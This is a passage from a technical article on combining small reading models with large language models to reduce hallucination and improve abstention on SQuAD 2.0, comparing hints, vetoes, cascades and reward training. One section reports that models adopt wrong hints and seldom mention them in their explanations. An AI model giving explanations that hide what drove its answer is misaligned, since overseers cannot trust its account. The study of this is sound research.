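Larger models seem to take more account of the stated accuracy of advice. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then gave them advice that supposedly came from another language model with a stated accuracy. They mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, but also GPT-4o and other models. The higher the stated accuracy, the more often Gemma switched to the recommended answer.

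Gemma still gave opposing advice too much weight, changing its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify. Advice that agreed with its first answer had close to the right effect. When the prompt stated an accuracy of 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, Gemma switched answers more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

When the advice disagreed with Gemma's first answer, Gemma switched 85% of the time if that answer was hidden from it, but 39% of the time if the answer was visible. SuperICL and SuperContext are more like the hidden condition, because the large model receives the advice before it has written an answer. Asking the model to answer first and then showing it the advice might make it less likely to copy, but would require a second request. It could also make the model keep its own hallucinations.

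In principle, a large model could compare the hint with its own certainty. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models factual questions with an option to abstain. The models abstained more often on questions where their confidence had been low in an earlier test without that option. Raising Gemma 3 27B's internal confidence signal made it abstain less often, and lowering the signal made it abstain more often. The study didn't test whether models can combine this signal with a confidence estimate from another system.

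### What happens when the small model is often wrong?

Xu and colleagues tested this with ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool language models while keeping the meaning clear to other people. As in MNLI, the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The writers collected the pairs in three rounds, and RoBERTa itself was one of the models they tried to fool in the second and third. The accuracies, in percent, were:

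| | Large model alone | RoBERTa-large alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 59.50 | 41.60 | 56.10 |
| Round 2 | 52.40 | 27.40 | 42.70 |
| Round 3 | 52.58 | 24.58 | 44.17 |
| All | 54.69 | 30.78 | 47.44 |

The hints lowered the large model's accuracy by about seven points overall. The drop was larger on the second and third rounds, where RoBERTa-large was less accurate than random guessing among three labels.

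Still, the large model was far from copying the hints. To score 16.7 points higher than the hints, it must have overridden at least 16.7% of them, compared with 0.22% on MNLI. It did this even though the solved examples in the prompt came from MNLI, where RoBERTa-large was right almost 90% of the time, which made the hints look much more reliable than they were. The large model adjusted to the harder data, but not enough.

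A fixed small model's suggestions should become less useful as large models improve. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) tested twelve models on eight types of problem and found that the same suggestions could help weak models and harm strong ones. On SQuAD 2.0, a small model that corrects many of ChatGPT's errors might mostly distract a newer model that already abstains reliably.

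Reading models also lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. The deepset model gets an EM of 87.2% on the first version of SQuAD, which contains only answerable questions. On other sets of answerable questions, its EM is:

- 84.4% on New York Times articles
- 82.3% on newer Wikipedia articles
- 74.7% on Reddit posts
- 72.5% on Amazon reviews
- 35.9% on AdversarialQA, whose questions people wrote to defeat reading models

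The drop on ordinary text is smaller when measured by F1, which gives partial credit. The model's F1 falls from 93.6 on SQuAD to 86.3 on Amazon reviews. The drop on AdversarialQA is severe by either measure. None of these datasets contains unanswerable questions, so they don't show how accurate the model's "no answer" predictions are on text from new sources. The SuperContext experiment doesn't show this either, because its small model was trained and tested on questions from the same dataset.

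### Two errors that the large model can inherit

The first is a false "no answer". Suppose the invented library passage used earlier also said "The city hired Tomas Reyl to draw up plans for the wing." The question "Who designed the children's wing?" would then be answerable, but a small model might not connect drawing up plans with designing, and so give the hint "?". If the large model followed that hint, it would over-abstain instead of answering correctly.

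The second error is a confident wrong span. The original passage doesn't name the wing's designer, but the small model might suggest "Edith Marlow", who designed the reading room. A large model that would otherwise have abstained could then wrongly answer with her name. This error also occurs on answerable questions, where the hint can lead the large model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

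A user is more likely to notice a false "no answer", because the user can see that the system found nothing and can check the document. A wrong span is harder to notice because its words appear in the passage.

Even good reading models make these errors regularly. On SQuAD 2.0, deepset's smaller model, RoBERTa-base, answered about 18% of the unanswerable questions and failed on about 22% of the answerable ones.

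A wrong span is especially dangerous if the large model already favors it. Kawada and Kellis describe the effect of a suggestion with a formula that can be simplified to

```
final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + effect of the suggestion
```

where the log-odds compare the suggested answer with an alternative. Under Bayes' rule, *w* would be 1, so the suggestion would be added to everything the model already believed. On arithmetic problems, they measured values between 0.20 and 0.65, meaning that the models discounted their own initial judgment. The discount was larger when the suggestion appeared as the output of a tool than when it came from a user.

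Because *w* was still above zero, a suggestion was more persuasive if the model had already considered it likely. One example is a calculator that reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the answer is 127. A model already prone to that mistake becomes more likely to make it after seeing the false report. Errors that matched a model's own typical mistakes reduced its accuracy more than the same number of random errors.

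On SQuAD 2.0, the two models are quite likely to make the same mistakes, because the passage for each unanswerable question contains a plausible wrong answer. The small model's prediction could then appear to confirm the large model's error, even though both errors had the same cause.

Asking the large model to check the hint may not stop it from copying a wrong one. When Kawada and Kellis asked models to judge a wrong answer separately, the models often rejected it. When the same answer appeared as outside evidence in a problem they had to solve, they adopted it anyway, in 93–100% of cases on logic problems. The SuperContext prompt for SQuAD 2.0 asks ChatGPT to explain its reasoning, but a model that can detect a bad hint may still use it.

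More reasoning may help in some cases. Guo and colleagues let their models reason before answering and found values of *w* close to 1, so those models gave about the right weight to their initial judgment but still gave too much to the suggestion. Kawada and Kellis found that extended reasoning made one model less likely to adopt bad suggestions.

### Do newer models resist wrong hints better?

Current evidence gives little reason to expect the large model to weigh the small model's advice. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models from 2025 on 100 multiple-choice medical questions, adding a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" that pointed to a wrong option.

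| | Accuracy without a hint | Chose the wrong option in the hint |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% |

With the hint, then, ChatGPT-5 could have been right on at most 26% of the questions. This is a harsh test because the prompt states the wrong answer as a fact, which a model may treat as an instruction. The wording "a potential answer" leaves more room to disagree. But the hint misled these models even though they were highly accurate on the questions without it.

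Weaker suggestions have smaller effects. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested several kinds of hint on 12 open reasoning models and measured how often they switched to the suggested answer. The average rate ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. OLMo-3.1-32B switched 34.0% of the time, compared with 26.3% for OLMo-3-7B.

*Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that wrong hints did little damage on advanced mathematics but more on intermediate mathematics and some logic problems. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed closer to its unassisted level than Gemini 2.0 Flash's did. None of these studies gave the same hints to successive generations of a model, so they can't show whether newer models resist wrong hints better. They also used multiple-choice or reasoning problems, whereas a model answering from a passage can check a suggested span against the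 text.

Engineers can't rely on a model's explanation to show whether it copied a hint. In the medical test, when ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the wrong hint, it almost never appeared in their explanations. It appeared in about half of Claude 4.1 Opus's. It is more reliable to run the same questions with the correct hint, a wrong hint and no hint, then count how often the answer changes. When the task includes unanswerable questions, the wrong hints should include both false "no answer" predictions and plausible spans, because a model may follow one kind but not the other.

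## Would the small model do better on its own, or with the power to block an answer?

Putting the small model's prediction in the prompt helps only if the large model uses it well. Engineers can avoid this dependence by using the small model alone or by letting its prediction block the large model's answer. On SQuAD 2.0, either option would probably have beaten SuperContext.

### The missing baseline

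Yang and colleagues reported the small model's own score in their classification tests but not on SQuAD 2.0. Scores from public models of the same type suggest that it would have had the best result in the table by a wide margin. deepset's RoBERTa-large gets an exact match of about 85% on the development set, and *RoBERTa* reports 86.8% on the separate test set, compared with 57.68% for ChatGPT with the hint.

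Even deepset's smaller model, RoBERTa-base, does far better than ChatGPT on unanswerable questions:

| | No-answer accuracy | Has-answer accuracy | EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 32.35 | 79.35 | 55.82 |
| ChatGPT with hint | 54.65 | 60.71 | 57.68 |
| RoBERTa-base alone | 81.80 | 77.94 | 79.87 |

If the model behind the hints was at least as accurate as RoBERTa-base, ChatGPT failed to abstain on at least 27% of the unanswerable questions (about 1,600) despite a correct "no answer" hint. It also failed to return a correct span given in the hint on at least 17% of the answerable questions (about 1,000). Malformed replies and the hint's awkward wording may explain some of these failures.

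Replacing ChatGPT with RoBERTa-base also involves a much smaller trade-off than adding the hint. No-answer accuracy rises by 49.5 points, and has-answer accuracy falls by 1.4 points. By the same break-even calculation as before, RoBERTa-base is more accurate overall than unassisted ChatGPT if more than about 3% of the questions are unanswerable, whereas the break-even share for the hint was 45.5%.

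This comparison favors the small model, which learned from the dataset's own training questions while ChatGPT received only instructions. Exact match also favors it, because an answer must match the expected span and large models often add words. *Question* (2024) compares small fine-tuned readers with large models on the full development set and gives both exact match and F1, which allows partial credit. The has-answer figures below follow from its overall scores and the number of questions of each type.

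| | No-answer accuracy | Has-answer EM | Has-answer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 83% | 76% | 81 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 33% | 66 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49% | 44% | 70 |

With partial credit, Llama's deficit on answerable questions shrinks from 44 points to 16, so much of it came from how Llama worded its answers. GPT-4 Turbo's low no-answer accuracy may also be partly due to the format of its replies, since GPT-4 scored 77% in *llama squad*. But neither large model beat the small one on any of these measures.

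### Why keep the large model?

SQuAD 2.0 suits small reading models because every answer in it is a span of the passage, but many useful answers to other questions are not spans. In the library passage used earlier, the library opened in 1931 and the city added the children's wing in 1964. If someone asks how many years passed between the two, the answer is 33, which appears nowhere in the text. A model that can only select spans has to pick a wrong one or predict "no answer".

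Some answers also depend on combining facts from different parts of a text. Joren and colleagues give the example of a text which says that Bob's mother is Alice and, separately, that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Together, these facts show that Bob was born in New York. Knowing only that his mother was born there would not be enough. A small reader that processes a long document in pieces may never get both facts in the same piece.

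The small model's advantage would also shrink on unfamiliar documents, and fine-tuning it for a new domain takes labeled questions that a company may not have.

The small model alone is probably the better choice for short factual lookups in familiar documents when there are plenty of labeled examples, and it's cheaper to run. If users need explanations, calculations or answers drawn from several documents, the large model has to write the reply, and engineers need another way to use what the small model has learned about unanswerable questions.

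### How a veto works

A veto keeps the small model's prediction out of the prompt. The large model answers as usual, and a program then decides whether the user sees the answer:

```
answer = large_model(question, passage)
p      = classifier(question, passage)    (probability that the passage has the answer)
output = answer if p ≥ t, otherwise "?"
```

With a veto, the large model can't ignore the small model's prediction. A veto can only turn answers into abstentions, so it can't lower no-answer accuracy or raise has-answer accuracy. Raising the threshold *t* blocks more answers.

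We can work out the worst case for a veto on ChatGPT's unassisted answers from the published scores. Suppose the program blocks an answer whenever RoBERTa-base predicts "no answer":

```
no-answer accuracy:   at least 81.8
has-answer accuracy:  at least 79.35 − 22.06 = 57.3
exact match:          at least 0.5007 × 81.8 + 0.4993 × 57.3 = 69.6
```

The first line holds because whenever RoBERTa-base correctly abstains, the whole system does too. The second line assumes that all of RoBERTa-base's failures on answerable questions (22.06% of them) were false "no answer" predictions, and that each one blocked a right answer from ChatGPT. The true loss would almost certainly be smaller. The worst case is still about 12 points better than the hint's exact match of 57.68%, but it is below RoBERTa-base's 79.9%, so running ChatGPT with the veto might not be worthwhile on this dataset.

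### A test of vetoes on SQuAD 2.0

Zhang and colleagues tested vetoes in detail on the same development set. Their classifier is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total to a probability. Its inputs are the large model's internal activity after it has processed the prompt but before it writes anything, so there is no separate small model. This takes very little extra computation, but it requires access to the large model's internals.

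The large models were Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Zhang and colleagues instructed each to output "UNANSWERABLE" if the passage did not supply the answer, and saved one reply from each model to each of the 11,873 questions. They applied every veto to the same saved replies, so any difference in score came from which answers the veto blocked. This is a cleaner comparison than SuperContext allows, because changing a hint in SuperContext also changes the large model's reply.

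| | Qwen F1 | Gemma F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No veto | 81.51 | 70.65 |
| Veto based on internal activity | 82.70 | 78.85 |
| Veto based on the probability of "UNANSWERABLE" | 81.67 | 78.12 |
| Veto based on both | 83.82 | 79.69 |

The internal-activity veto helped Gemma by 8.2 points (confidence interval 6.9 to 9.6). Qwen gained 1.2 points (−0.2 to 2.6), so the veto may have made no difference there. The simpler veto in the third row uses only the probability that the large model assigned to the abstention it was told to give. It did almost as well for Gemma, and the difference between the two vetoes could be due to chance.

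The number of answers that the internal-activity veto blocked explains why the models differ:

| | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked answers to unanswerable questions | 762 | 1,159 |
| Blocked answers that were exactly right | 558 | 157 |
| Break-even share of unanswerable questions | 42% | 12% |

The last row repeats the earlier break-even calculation with these counts, ignoring partially correct answers. Gemma's veto stopped about seven hallucinations for each correct answer it blocked, so it would raise accuracy even if only one question in eight were unanswerable. For Qwen, the veto's break-even share is hardly better than the hint's. Qwen already abstained fairly well without help, so there were fewer hallucinations for the veto to stop.

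None of the vetoes in the study beat a good small reader on this dataset. The best veto, which used Qwen with a different threshold, had an F1 of 84.2, compared with 88.3 for deepset's RoBERTa-large alone.

### The threshold and the training examples

Zhang and colleagues chose each threshold to maximize F1 on 128 saved replies to questions from other articles. They also tried a stricter rule that allowed the veto to let through answers to at most 5% of the unanswerable questions in that sample. Under this rule, the internal-activity veto lowered Gemma's F1 to 65.71, well below its score with no veto. The veto based on both signals did even worse, at 60.19, because it blocked exactly right answers to 3,078 questions, more than half of the answerable ones.

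For Qwen, a 10% limit gave a slightly higher F1 (83.13) than the threshold chosen to maximize F1 (82.70), which suggests that 128 replies are too few to set a threshold precisely. If about half of them were for unanswerable questions, a 5% limit would have allowed only three mistakes, and one unusual question could have moved the threshold far. A team that wants a strict limit on hallucinations should probably label at least several hundred unanswerable questions of its own.

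The choice of training examples also mattered. A classifier needs examples of unanswerable questions, and an easy way to make them is to delete the passage. Zhang and colleagues compared classifiers trained on these empty examples with classifiers trained on the original ones, in which the passage is on topic but lacks the answer. In tests on the training articles, the classifiers trained on empty examples separated answerable questions from those with no passage almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.998. When the unanswerable questions came with their original passages, the AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.92, depending on the model and on which layer supplied the activity. Testing only on empty passages would not have revealed this weakness.

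With Qwen, the veto trained on empty examples blocked 1,060 right answers instead of 558 and stopped only about 100 more hallucinations. Its F1 was 78.71, lower than with no veto. A better threshold could not have fully fixed this, because the classifier also ranked the questions less well. For Gemma, however, empty examples worked slightly better than the original passages with a simpler classifier, based on the difference between the average activity for answerable and unanswerable questions.

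High scores can also come from a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues tested their classifiers on RepLiQA, a set of questions about fictional documents. Averaging the accuracies on answerable and unanswerable questions, the classifiers scored 91.6% for Qwen and 86.8% for Gemma. A classifier given only the word counts of the question and document scored 95.3%, so the unanswerable questions in RepLiQA evidently differ from the others in ways unrelated to what the document says. On SQuAD 2.0, the word-count classifier scored 52.7%, close to chance, which makes results on that dataset much better evidence that a classifier is relating the question to the passage. Anyone building a veto can run the same check on their own data in a few minutes.

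### "Is the answer in the passage?" and "Is this answer right?"

A perfect answerability classifier would still let many wrong answers through. If the library passage named the architects of both the reading room and the children's wing, a question about the wing would be answerable, so the veto would not stop the large model from giving the wrong architect.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) found that different signals are useful for the two problems. The study tested five open models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, on general questions without a passage. Half of the questions had no determinate answer. The table shows the range of AUCs across the models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

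| Signal | Right answers vs. wrong answers | Answerable vs. unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Model's internal activity | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

A model's confidence in its answer predicted fairly well whether the answer was right, but poorly whether the question had an answer at all. The near-perfect scores for internal activity are misleading, since a classifier that used only the words of the question reached 0.87. Wagner therefore ran a harder test on questions from Reddit, half of which had a false premise. On these questions, internal activity had an AUC of 0.69–0.73, while confidence reached at most 0.58.

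Wagner then required an answer to pass a threshold on each signal. Together, the thresholds had to let through answers to at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most half of the wrong answers to answerable ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, they let through 12 of the 16 right answers in the test sample, compared with 7 for a threshold on answerability alone and 5 for one on confidence alone. Sixteen answers are far too few to measure the benefit precisely, but the result fits the argument that a threshold on a single score has to be very strict to control both kinds of error.

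A small reading model could help with both problems, because it outputs a span and a probability of "no answer". A program could block the large model's answer if the small model predicts "no answer", or if the two models pick different spans. The second check would miss cases where both models pick the same wrong answer.

### Classifiers before and after the answer

A classifier can also block an answer before the large model writes anything. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (Kusuma, Qorib and Ng, 2026) describes a system for trivia questions that retrieves ten documents from the large model's training data. A classifier judges whether each document is sufficient to answer the question. If none is, the system replies "I don't know". Otherwise the large model answers from the first sufficient document. The classifier is a fine-tuned copy of the 12-billion-parameter model that writes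 the answers, so it isn't small.

The system's main score combines the accuracy of the answers it gives with the share of answerable questions it gets right. The classifier raised this score from 19.7 to 58.6, but this comparison exaggerates the benefit because Kusuma and colleagues had trained the answering model only on documents that contained the answer, so it never learned to decline. When they used an answering model without that training, the classifier raised the score from 40.0 to 46.6. It also raised the share of answerable questions answered correctly from 41.1% to 43.6%, which a veto could not do, because it also chose which document the large model received.

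Blocking every answer that the supplied text doesn't support can be too strict for users who only want the right answer, since large models often know the missing fact. Joren and colleagues therefore combined a 24-billion-parameter model's yes-or-no judgment of whether the text was sufficient with the answering model's own estimate that its answer was right. A logistic regression turned these into one score, and the system abstained when the score was too low. For the same share of questions answered, accuracy on those questions was up to 10 percentage points higher than with the model's own estimate alone. Adding the judgment about the text made no difference for Gemma 27B on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. Gemma was right on only 18.4% of those questions, and the regression gave the judgment a weight of zero.

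A checker that runs after the large model has answered can examine the answer itself. In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to judge whether a document supports a claim and to justify the judgment. On RAGTruth, which contains real errors by language models working from documents, its average accuracy across supported and unsupported claims was 84.0%, compared with 84.3% for GPT-4o. The model scored 83.7% before this training, so the training added very little on this test. Over a broader set of eleven tests, the training raised the average from 73.8% to 75.7%.

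The checker's 84% accuracy may be too low for blocking answers automatically. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinations and that the checker is wrong 16% of the time on both kinds of answer. It would block 84 hallucinations, but also 144 supported answers. A company might do better to show users a warning and the checker's justification. The checker also needs a complete claim to judge. The name "Edith Marlow" appears in the library passage, but the claim "Edith Marlow designed the children's wing" is unsupported, so a program would first have to combine the question and the short answer into a full sentence.

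### Passing on only the difficult questions

In a cascade, the small model answers first, and the program sends the question to the large model only when the small model's confidence is below a threshold. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, propose training the small model for this by raising its confidence when its prediction is right and pushing its probabilities toward an even spread across the options when the prediction is wrong.

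Their method assumes that the large model is strictly better, so that the small model also fails on every question the large one gets wrong. ChatGPT and RoBERTa-base don't fit this assumption, because on at least 49% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, RoBERTa-base correctly abstained and unassisted ChatGPT did not. A cascade that passed doubtful cases to ChatGPT would turn some correct abstentions into hallucinations. A cascade would make more sense with a newer large model that abstains reliably.

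Cascades can save a lot of money when the large model is better. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) simulated them on 2,100 decisions about whether a student's explanation met a marking criterion. Claude Haiku 4.5 made each decision and stated its confidence, and Claude Opus 4.6 took over the low-confidence cases. Agreement with human markers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.783 for Haiku alone, 0.819 for Opus alone and 0.802 for the cascade, which cost 76% less than Opus alone. The same design failed with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as the small model because Gemini gave only three different confidence values across all the decisions, so no threshold could pick out enough of its mistakes.

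### What can a hint do that a veto can't?

A veto can only remove an answer, not improve it as a hint can. The table compares the two when the small model is a reader like RoBERTa-large.

| Situation | With a hint | With a veto |
|---|---|---|
| The large model would hallucinate, and the small model correctly predicts "no answer" | The large model may abstain | The system always abstains |
| The large model would abstain needlessly, and the small model has the right span | The large model may use the span | The abstention stands |
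| The large model would give a wrong answer, and the small model has the right span | The large model may correct itself | The wrong answer stands |
| The large model would answer correctly, and the small model wrongly predicts "no answer" | The large model may override the hint | The user loses the right answer |
| The large model would abstain correctly, and the small model suggests a wrong span | The large model may copy the span | The abstention stands |

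Every entry in the hint column depends on what the large model does with the hint, and ChatGPT seems to have failed to use many good hints on SQuAD 2.0. The veto's results are easier to predict, because engineers can save the large model's answers once and test any number of thresholds on them without running it again. A veto also doesn't change the prompt, so it can't disrupt the format of the replies, as the hint seems to have done with ChatGPT's JSON.

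The fourth row is the main argument for a hint. If a user asks how many years separate 1931 and 1964, a span reader may predict "no answer" because no span fits. A veto would then block the correct answer of 33. A large model given the same prediction as a hint could do the subtraction and override the hint.

*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) compared an instruction in the prompt with a block outside it, although neither used a trained classifier. The instruction told the model to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. The block used a score that combined agreement between repeated answers, stability when the question was reworded, and word overlap with the supplied text. On 50 questions, the instruction eliminated hallucinations by GPT-4o but made it decline one of the ten answerable questions. The block allowed answers to all ten, but also to seven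 of the ten questions whose sources contradicted each other, because GPT-4o chose one source and stuck to it. For GPT-4o, using both was no more accurate than using the instruction alone.

The block mattered more for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a separate test of 100 questions with no supplied text, the model followed the instruction to abstain only 62 times, while the block stopped all 100 answers. A hint has the same weakness as the instruction, because both depend on how well the large model responds to its prompt.

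A program can also let a classifier choose the prompt. Wagner tried this on the Reddit questions with Llama 3.1 8B, using a prompt that asked the model to point out any false assumption instead of answering. With this prompt on every question, the model objected to 74% of the questions with false premises, but also to 57% of the sound ones. Wagner then used the prompt only for the 35% of questions that a classifier based on internal activity rated most doubtful, and the model objected to 42% of the questions with false premises and 14% of the sound ones. Choosing the same number of questions at random gave 26% and 20%, so the classifier improved the selection.

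For questions about a passage, a small reading model's predictions could determine when the large model's prompt includes an instruction to abstain. Such an instruction, like the one Slobodkin and colleagues tested, lowers accuracy somewhat on answerable questions when every prompt includes it. If the program added it only when the small model predicted "no answer", most answerable questions would keep their ordinary prompt, and the large model could still answer when the small model was wrong.

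## Can a large model learn to say "I don't know" without a small model?

Large models can often abstain well without a small model. In a 2023 test on SQuAD 2.0, adding one sentence to the prompt raised three large models' no-answer accuracy by more than 50 points. Training can also teach a model to abstain, though the model then usually gives fewer right answers. A small model could still help if the large model is weak, or if "unanswerable" has a special meaning in the user's organization.

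### Adding an instruction to the prompt

Slobodkin and colleagues tested Flan-T5, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML on the full SQuAD 2.0 development set. The first prompt only asked the model to answer a question about the passage. The second added "If it cannot be answered based on the passage, reply 'unanswerable'". The table shows the zero-shot results in percent. The no-answer figures are calculated from the published exact-match scores on all questions and on answerable ones.

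| | No-answer accuracy, plain prompt | With instruction | Has-answer accuracy, plain prompt | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) | 23 | 87 | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| Flan-UL2 (20 billion) | 30 | 88 | 89.0 | 87.8 |
| OPT-IML (30 billion) | 28 | 82 | 87.6 | 80.2 |

For Flan-T5, the instruction raises overall accuracy if more than about 3% of questions are unanswerable. The break-even share for SuperContext's hint was 45.5%.

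These models had probably seen SQuAD or similar datasets in training, so the task was familiar to them. The instruction cost more on real search queries, where it lowered Flan-T5's has-answer accuracy from 65.5% to 56.3%. Across all three models and three datasets, has-answer accuracy fell by about five points on average. (The published figure of 7.1% is relative to the starting scores.)

Other models may respond much less to an instruction to abstain. In the SuperContext experiment, ChatGPT's prompt probably included an instruction to output "?" when the answer was missing, even in the version without a hint, yet ChatGPT abstained on only 32% of the unanswerable questions.

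The wording of the instruction also matters. On a separate set of 400 SQuAD questions, Flan-T5 reached an exact match of 85.0% with the instruction above, but 60.5% with "If you don't know the answer, reply 'IDK'". The other two models also did worse with the second wording, probably because the first instruction directs the model to the passage, while the second refers to the model's own knowledge.

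Adding solved examples to the prompt has a less predictable effect. Two answerable examples lowered OPT-IML's F1 at recognizing unanswerable questions from 43.9 to 10.0, but adding the instruction to the same prompt raised it to 75.0. Sixteen examples similarly made ChatGPT abstain less often. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) gave three sizes of Qwen2.5 five solved examples, one of which had an unanswerable question. The share of unanswerable questions that the model refused rose from 9% to 59% for the 3-billion-parameter version and from 57% to 66% for the 32-billion version, but fell from 47% to 46% for the 7-billion version. Engineers therefore need to test a prompt on the model they plan to use.

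### How can a model have the information and still answer?

Slobodkin and colleagues also looked inside the models for signs that a question was unanswerable. For each dataset, they trained a simple linear classifier on 800 questions, half of them unanswerable. The classifier's input was the activity in the model's last layer as the model began its reply.

With the plain prompt on SQuAD 2.0, Flan-T5's replies had an F1 of 37.3 at recognizing unanswerable questions, while the classifier had an F1 of 89.9. A control classifier scored only 40.1. Its input was the model's representation of the same token before any processing, which should contain no information about the passage. So Flan-T5's processing had produced a good deal of information about whether the passage contained the answer, but its replies mostly didn't reflect it.

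The information did have some influence, since Flan-UL2's F1 fell from 50.1 to 31.2 when the researchers removed the relevant pattern from its activity. The model also often ranked abstention just below the reply it gave. When the program generated three candidate replies and abstained if any of them was an abstention, F1 rose from 50.1 to 65.4.

In *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024) found a signal for identifying unanswerable questions that requires no labeled training examples. At each layer, they measured how much the passage helped the model predict the words of the question, then added up the results. The total separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than the measurement at the last layer alone.

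The most detailed account of why models don't act on this information comes from Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions each from SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and a set of questions with no definite answer. Before a model writes anything, it scores every token that could come first. Some tokens typically start an abstention, and the researchers treated all the others as starting an answer. They then calculated

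```
margin = highest score for a token that starts an answer
         − highest score for a token that starts an abstention
```

A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched the full reply 97.6% of the time.

The margin separated the two kinds of question fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.81. Even so, it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Invented numbers show how both can be true:

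| | Push towards answering | Push towards abstaining | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 8 | 1 | 7 | Answers |
| Unanswerable question | 8 | 5 | 3 | Answers |

Someone who could see the margins would know which question was more doubtful. But the model answers any question whose margin is above zero, so it answers both.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to components of each model and found that typically about 5% of them mattered most. Components that favored answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while those that favored abstaining tended to act later, often too weakly to reverse the models' lean toward answering. Even when the researchers multiplied the output of the abstaining components by 1,000, the models answered some unanswerable questions.

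The models also erred toward not answering, with a negative margin for about 32% of the answerable questions. Moving the threshold away from zero would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

To reduce both, Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the separate contributions of the important components. It judged answerability correctly 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The classifier could do better because adding the contributions into a single margin discards information, since two large opposing contributions can produce the same total as two small ones but may mean something different. Some of the gain may have come from learning features of the three datasets. On two datasets that the classifier was not trained on, the average gain was 6.9 points.

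### What does this mean for a hint?

If the large model already represents internally that the answer is missing, a "no answer" hint gives it no new information. The hint can still make abstention more likely, but so can a fixed instruction, which doesn't require a second model. With Flan-T5, for example, adding the instruction greatly improved the replies but barely changed the F1 of the classifier reading the model's internal activity, which went from 89.9 to 89.4. The instruction changed how the model used information it already had.

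A hint adds information only when the small model detects something that the large model missed, which is more likely when the large model is weak. On SQuAD 2.0, the margin for Llama 3.2 3B had an AUC of only 0.64, the lowest of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, so an accurate reading model could add a lot of information. The highest AUC was 0.91, for Qwen 3.5 9B on MuSiQue, which leaves less for a second model to add.

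The SuperContext experiment used ChatGPT, and outside researchers can't run the same check on it because they can't examine its internal activity. The experiment's 22-point gain could have come from new information, a stronger push towards abstaining, or both.

### Rewarding "I don't know" in training

Ordinary grading rewards guessing, as explained earlier, but developers can choose different rewards. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave a model 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and *r* points for "I don't know". Training then made replies with higher rewards more likely. If the model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, the average rewards are

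```
answering:   p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1
abstaining:  r

abstaining pays when  p < (1 + r) / 2
```

Suppose *r* is 0.3. A model that is 60% sure gets an average reward of 0.2 by answering, so it should abstain and get 0.3. At 80%, the average reward for answering is 0.6, so it should answer. The two choices have the same average reward at 65%.

Jha and colleagues tested this on medical exam questions with four possible answers, plus an "I don't know" option. The results for Qwen3-4B, in percent, were:

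| Reward for "I don't know" | Abstaining pays below | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 65.4 | 27.3 | 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, abstaining gives a higher expected reward than answering only when the model's chance of being right is below 25%. Guessing at random among four options already gives a 25% chance, so abstaining is never worthwhile, and the model stopped doing it. With a reward of 0.3, the model gave 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 17 fewer right ones. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have left it with about 41% of questions right instead of 48%, so it chose which questions to skip somewhat better than chance. The test set had only about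 100 questions, so differences of several points may not mean much.

The same reward made a weaker model, Granite 3.3 2B, abstain on every question instead of learning which ones to answer. It had been right on 47% of the questions, so answering all of them would have earned an average reward slightly below zero, while always abstaining earned 0.3.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, explain why training can get stuck there. Once a model abstains almost every time, it produces very few answers that training could reward, and the updates to its parameters become tiny. They used rewards of 1 for a right answer, *c* for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, so abstaining pays when confidence is below *c*. Instead of maximizing the average reward directly, their method maximizes

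```
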